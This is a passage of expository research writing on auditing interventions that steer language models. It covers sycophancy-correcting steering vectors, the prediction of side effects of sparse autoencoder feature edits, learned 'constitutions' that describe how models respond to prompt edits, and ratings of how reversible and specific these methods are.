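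The result also depended on what the researchers measured. The only combination to pass the earlier test was one of Qwen's, but when three people rated free-form replies, Qwen's vector raised the rate of correct facts by less than 2 percentage points when the user was wrong, which was not significant. DeepSeek's vector raised it by 17 points, with no clear loss when the user was right. The researchers had also planned to use a model as a judge, but its ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to meet the standard they had set in advance.

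The study tested only vectors, but an auditor could use the same paired prompts to test the written instruction. If the instruction also lowered accuracy when users were right, its clear wording would have been misleading about its effect.

### Predicting an edit's side effects

Researchers usually discover an edit's side effects by making the edit and looking for them. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict them from information available before the edit. The study used 300 SAE features in each of four models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.1 8B.

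Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of short passages from Wikipedia and measured two properties. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the model's output scores in the same direction across passages:

stability = average of |cos(change on this passage, average change)|

Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the output scores. An edit with low collateral disturbs few other features relative to its effect on the output scores.

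The predictions used properties of the feature that can be measured without an edit, including how close its direction is to those of other features, which features are usually active alongside it, and how strongly its direction feeds into the output scores. A simple regression, fitted to some of the features, predicted the results for the rest. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed was 0.38 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.56 on GPT-2 Small and about 0.6 on the other two models.

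Duan then tested whether the predictions help someone choose features. The table compares features predicted to be clean with features predicted to be messy on new passages. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.486 / 4.010* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
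| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |

On Llama, the features predicted to be clean had about a quarter less collateral effect when edited but were no more stable. The most useful predictor differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. Training the regression that makes these predictions requires editing many features and measuring the results, so the method saves work only when many more features remain to screen.

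The method can help a developer make a shortlist, but it can't replace tests of the finished edit because it counts changes in SAE features rather than in behaviour. In the sycophancy case, an auditor could not tell from a low collateral score whether the edit had also weakened the model's refusals, as some steering vectors do.

### Describing the effects of prompt edits in words

A sentence in a prompt is easy to read, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose learning a written summary of which prompt changes affect a model. They call this summary a constitution, although it describes how the model reacts to edits rather than setting out principles for it to follow.

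The process starts with atomic concept edits, each of which adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt, such as changing "a sheep in a grassy field" to "a goat in a grassy field". A language model proposes the edits, the model under study responds to the edited prompts, and an automatic rater decides whether each response meets a chosen goal. The language model that proposed the edits then turns the results into a list of good and bad strategies.

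To improve the list, Kalibhat and colleagues gave it to a language model and asked it to predict which edits would succeed. They used the wrong predictions to revise the list, then repeated the process. This helps with an audit because it tests whether the words in the list help a reader predict what the model will do.

The three goals were to get replies of under 50 words, make maths problems harder for the model to solve, and make generated images match their descriptions less closely. The table gives the range across models. Success means reaching the goal within four edits.

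| Goal | Success without a constitution | Success with one | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short replies (7 models) | 26–34% | 49–93% | 87–97% |
| Harder maths problems (4 models) | 10–23% | 47–87% | 67–78% |
| Mismatched images (3 models) | 71–91% | 87–99% | 91–92% |

Constitutions increased the success rate by 186% on average, nearly tripling it. The gains ranged from 9% for GPT-Image to 768% for o4-mini on maths.

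Prediction accuracy matters more to an auditor than the success rate. Guessing would be right about half the time, so 67% to 78% accuracy on maths is useful but far from reliable. For short replies, revising the constitution barely improved the predictions. They were already accurate, perhaps because it is easy to guess that asking for brevity will shorten a reply.

Constitutions also differed between models. Adding irrelevant variables to a maths problem could make GPT-5 fail but rarely affected Gemini 2.5 or o4-mini. An auditor would therefore need a new constitution when the developer changes the model, even if the instruction stays the same.

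An auditor could adapt Kalibhat and colleagues' method to sycophancy, which they did not study. The rater would have to check that the model corrects users who are wrong and still agrees with users who are right. The constitution might then show, for example, that the instruction stops working when a user claims to be an expert. If the rater made systematic mistakes, however, the constitution would present those mistakes as the model's behaviour. It also would not explain the mechanism, because the method uses only prompts and responses.

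### Reversibility, locality and cost

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for comparing ways of adapting a model. Three are directly relevant to an audit: how easily someone can undo the change, how far it leaves other behaviour alone (which they call specificity), and how much computation and data it needs. The table gives their ratings in words.

| Method | Reversibility | Specificity | Computation | Data |
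|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Difference-of-means vectors | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Trained vectors | Good | Good | Mixed | Mixed |
| SAE edits | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |

Both routes are easy to reverse because neither changes the weights. An auditor can run the chatbot with and without the intervention and compare the replies. Each run should start with a new conversation, because removing the sentence or the vector halfway through leaves the earlier replies in the context, where they can keep influencing the model.

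The ratings for specificity are less convincing. Ostermann and colleagues give prompting a mixed rating because a prompt affects the model through its whole context, and a small change in wording can alter unrelated behaviour. They cite a loss of only 2% to 4% on a test of general knowledge as evidence in favour of difference-of-means vectors. But a precisely placed edit can still have broad effects. Maths accuracy collapsed when Bao and colleagues applied their vectors at every token. Ostermann and colleagues describe their ratings, which they based on earlier studies, as "indicative rather than definitive".

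SAE edits are rated poorly because they require training an SAE, which a developer can skip if someone has already published one for the model. None of the ratings includes the work of auditing. Changing the sentence's wording or the vector's strength can change the side effects, so the auditor has to retest for them after each revision.
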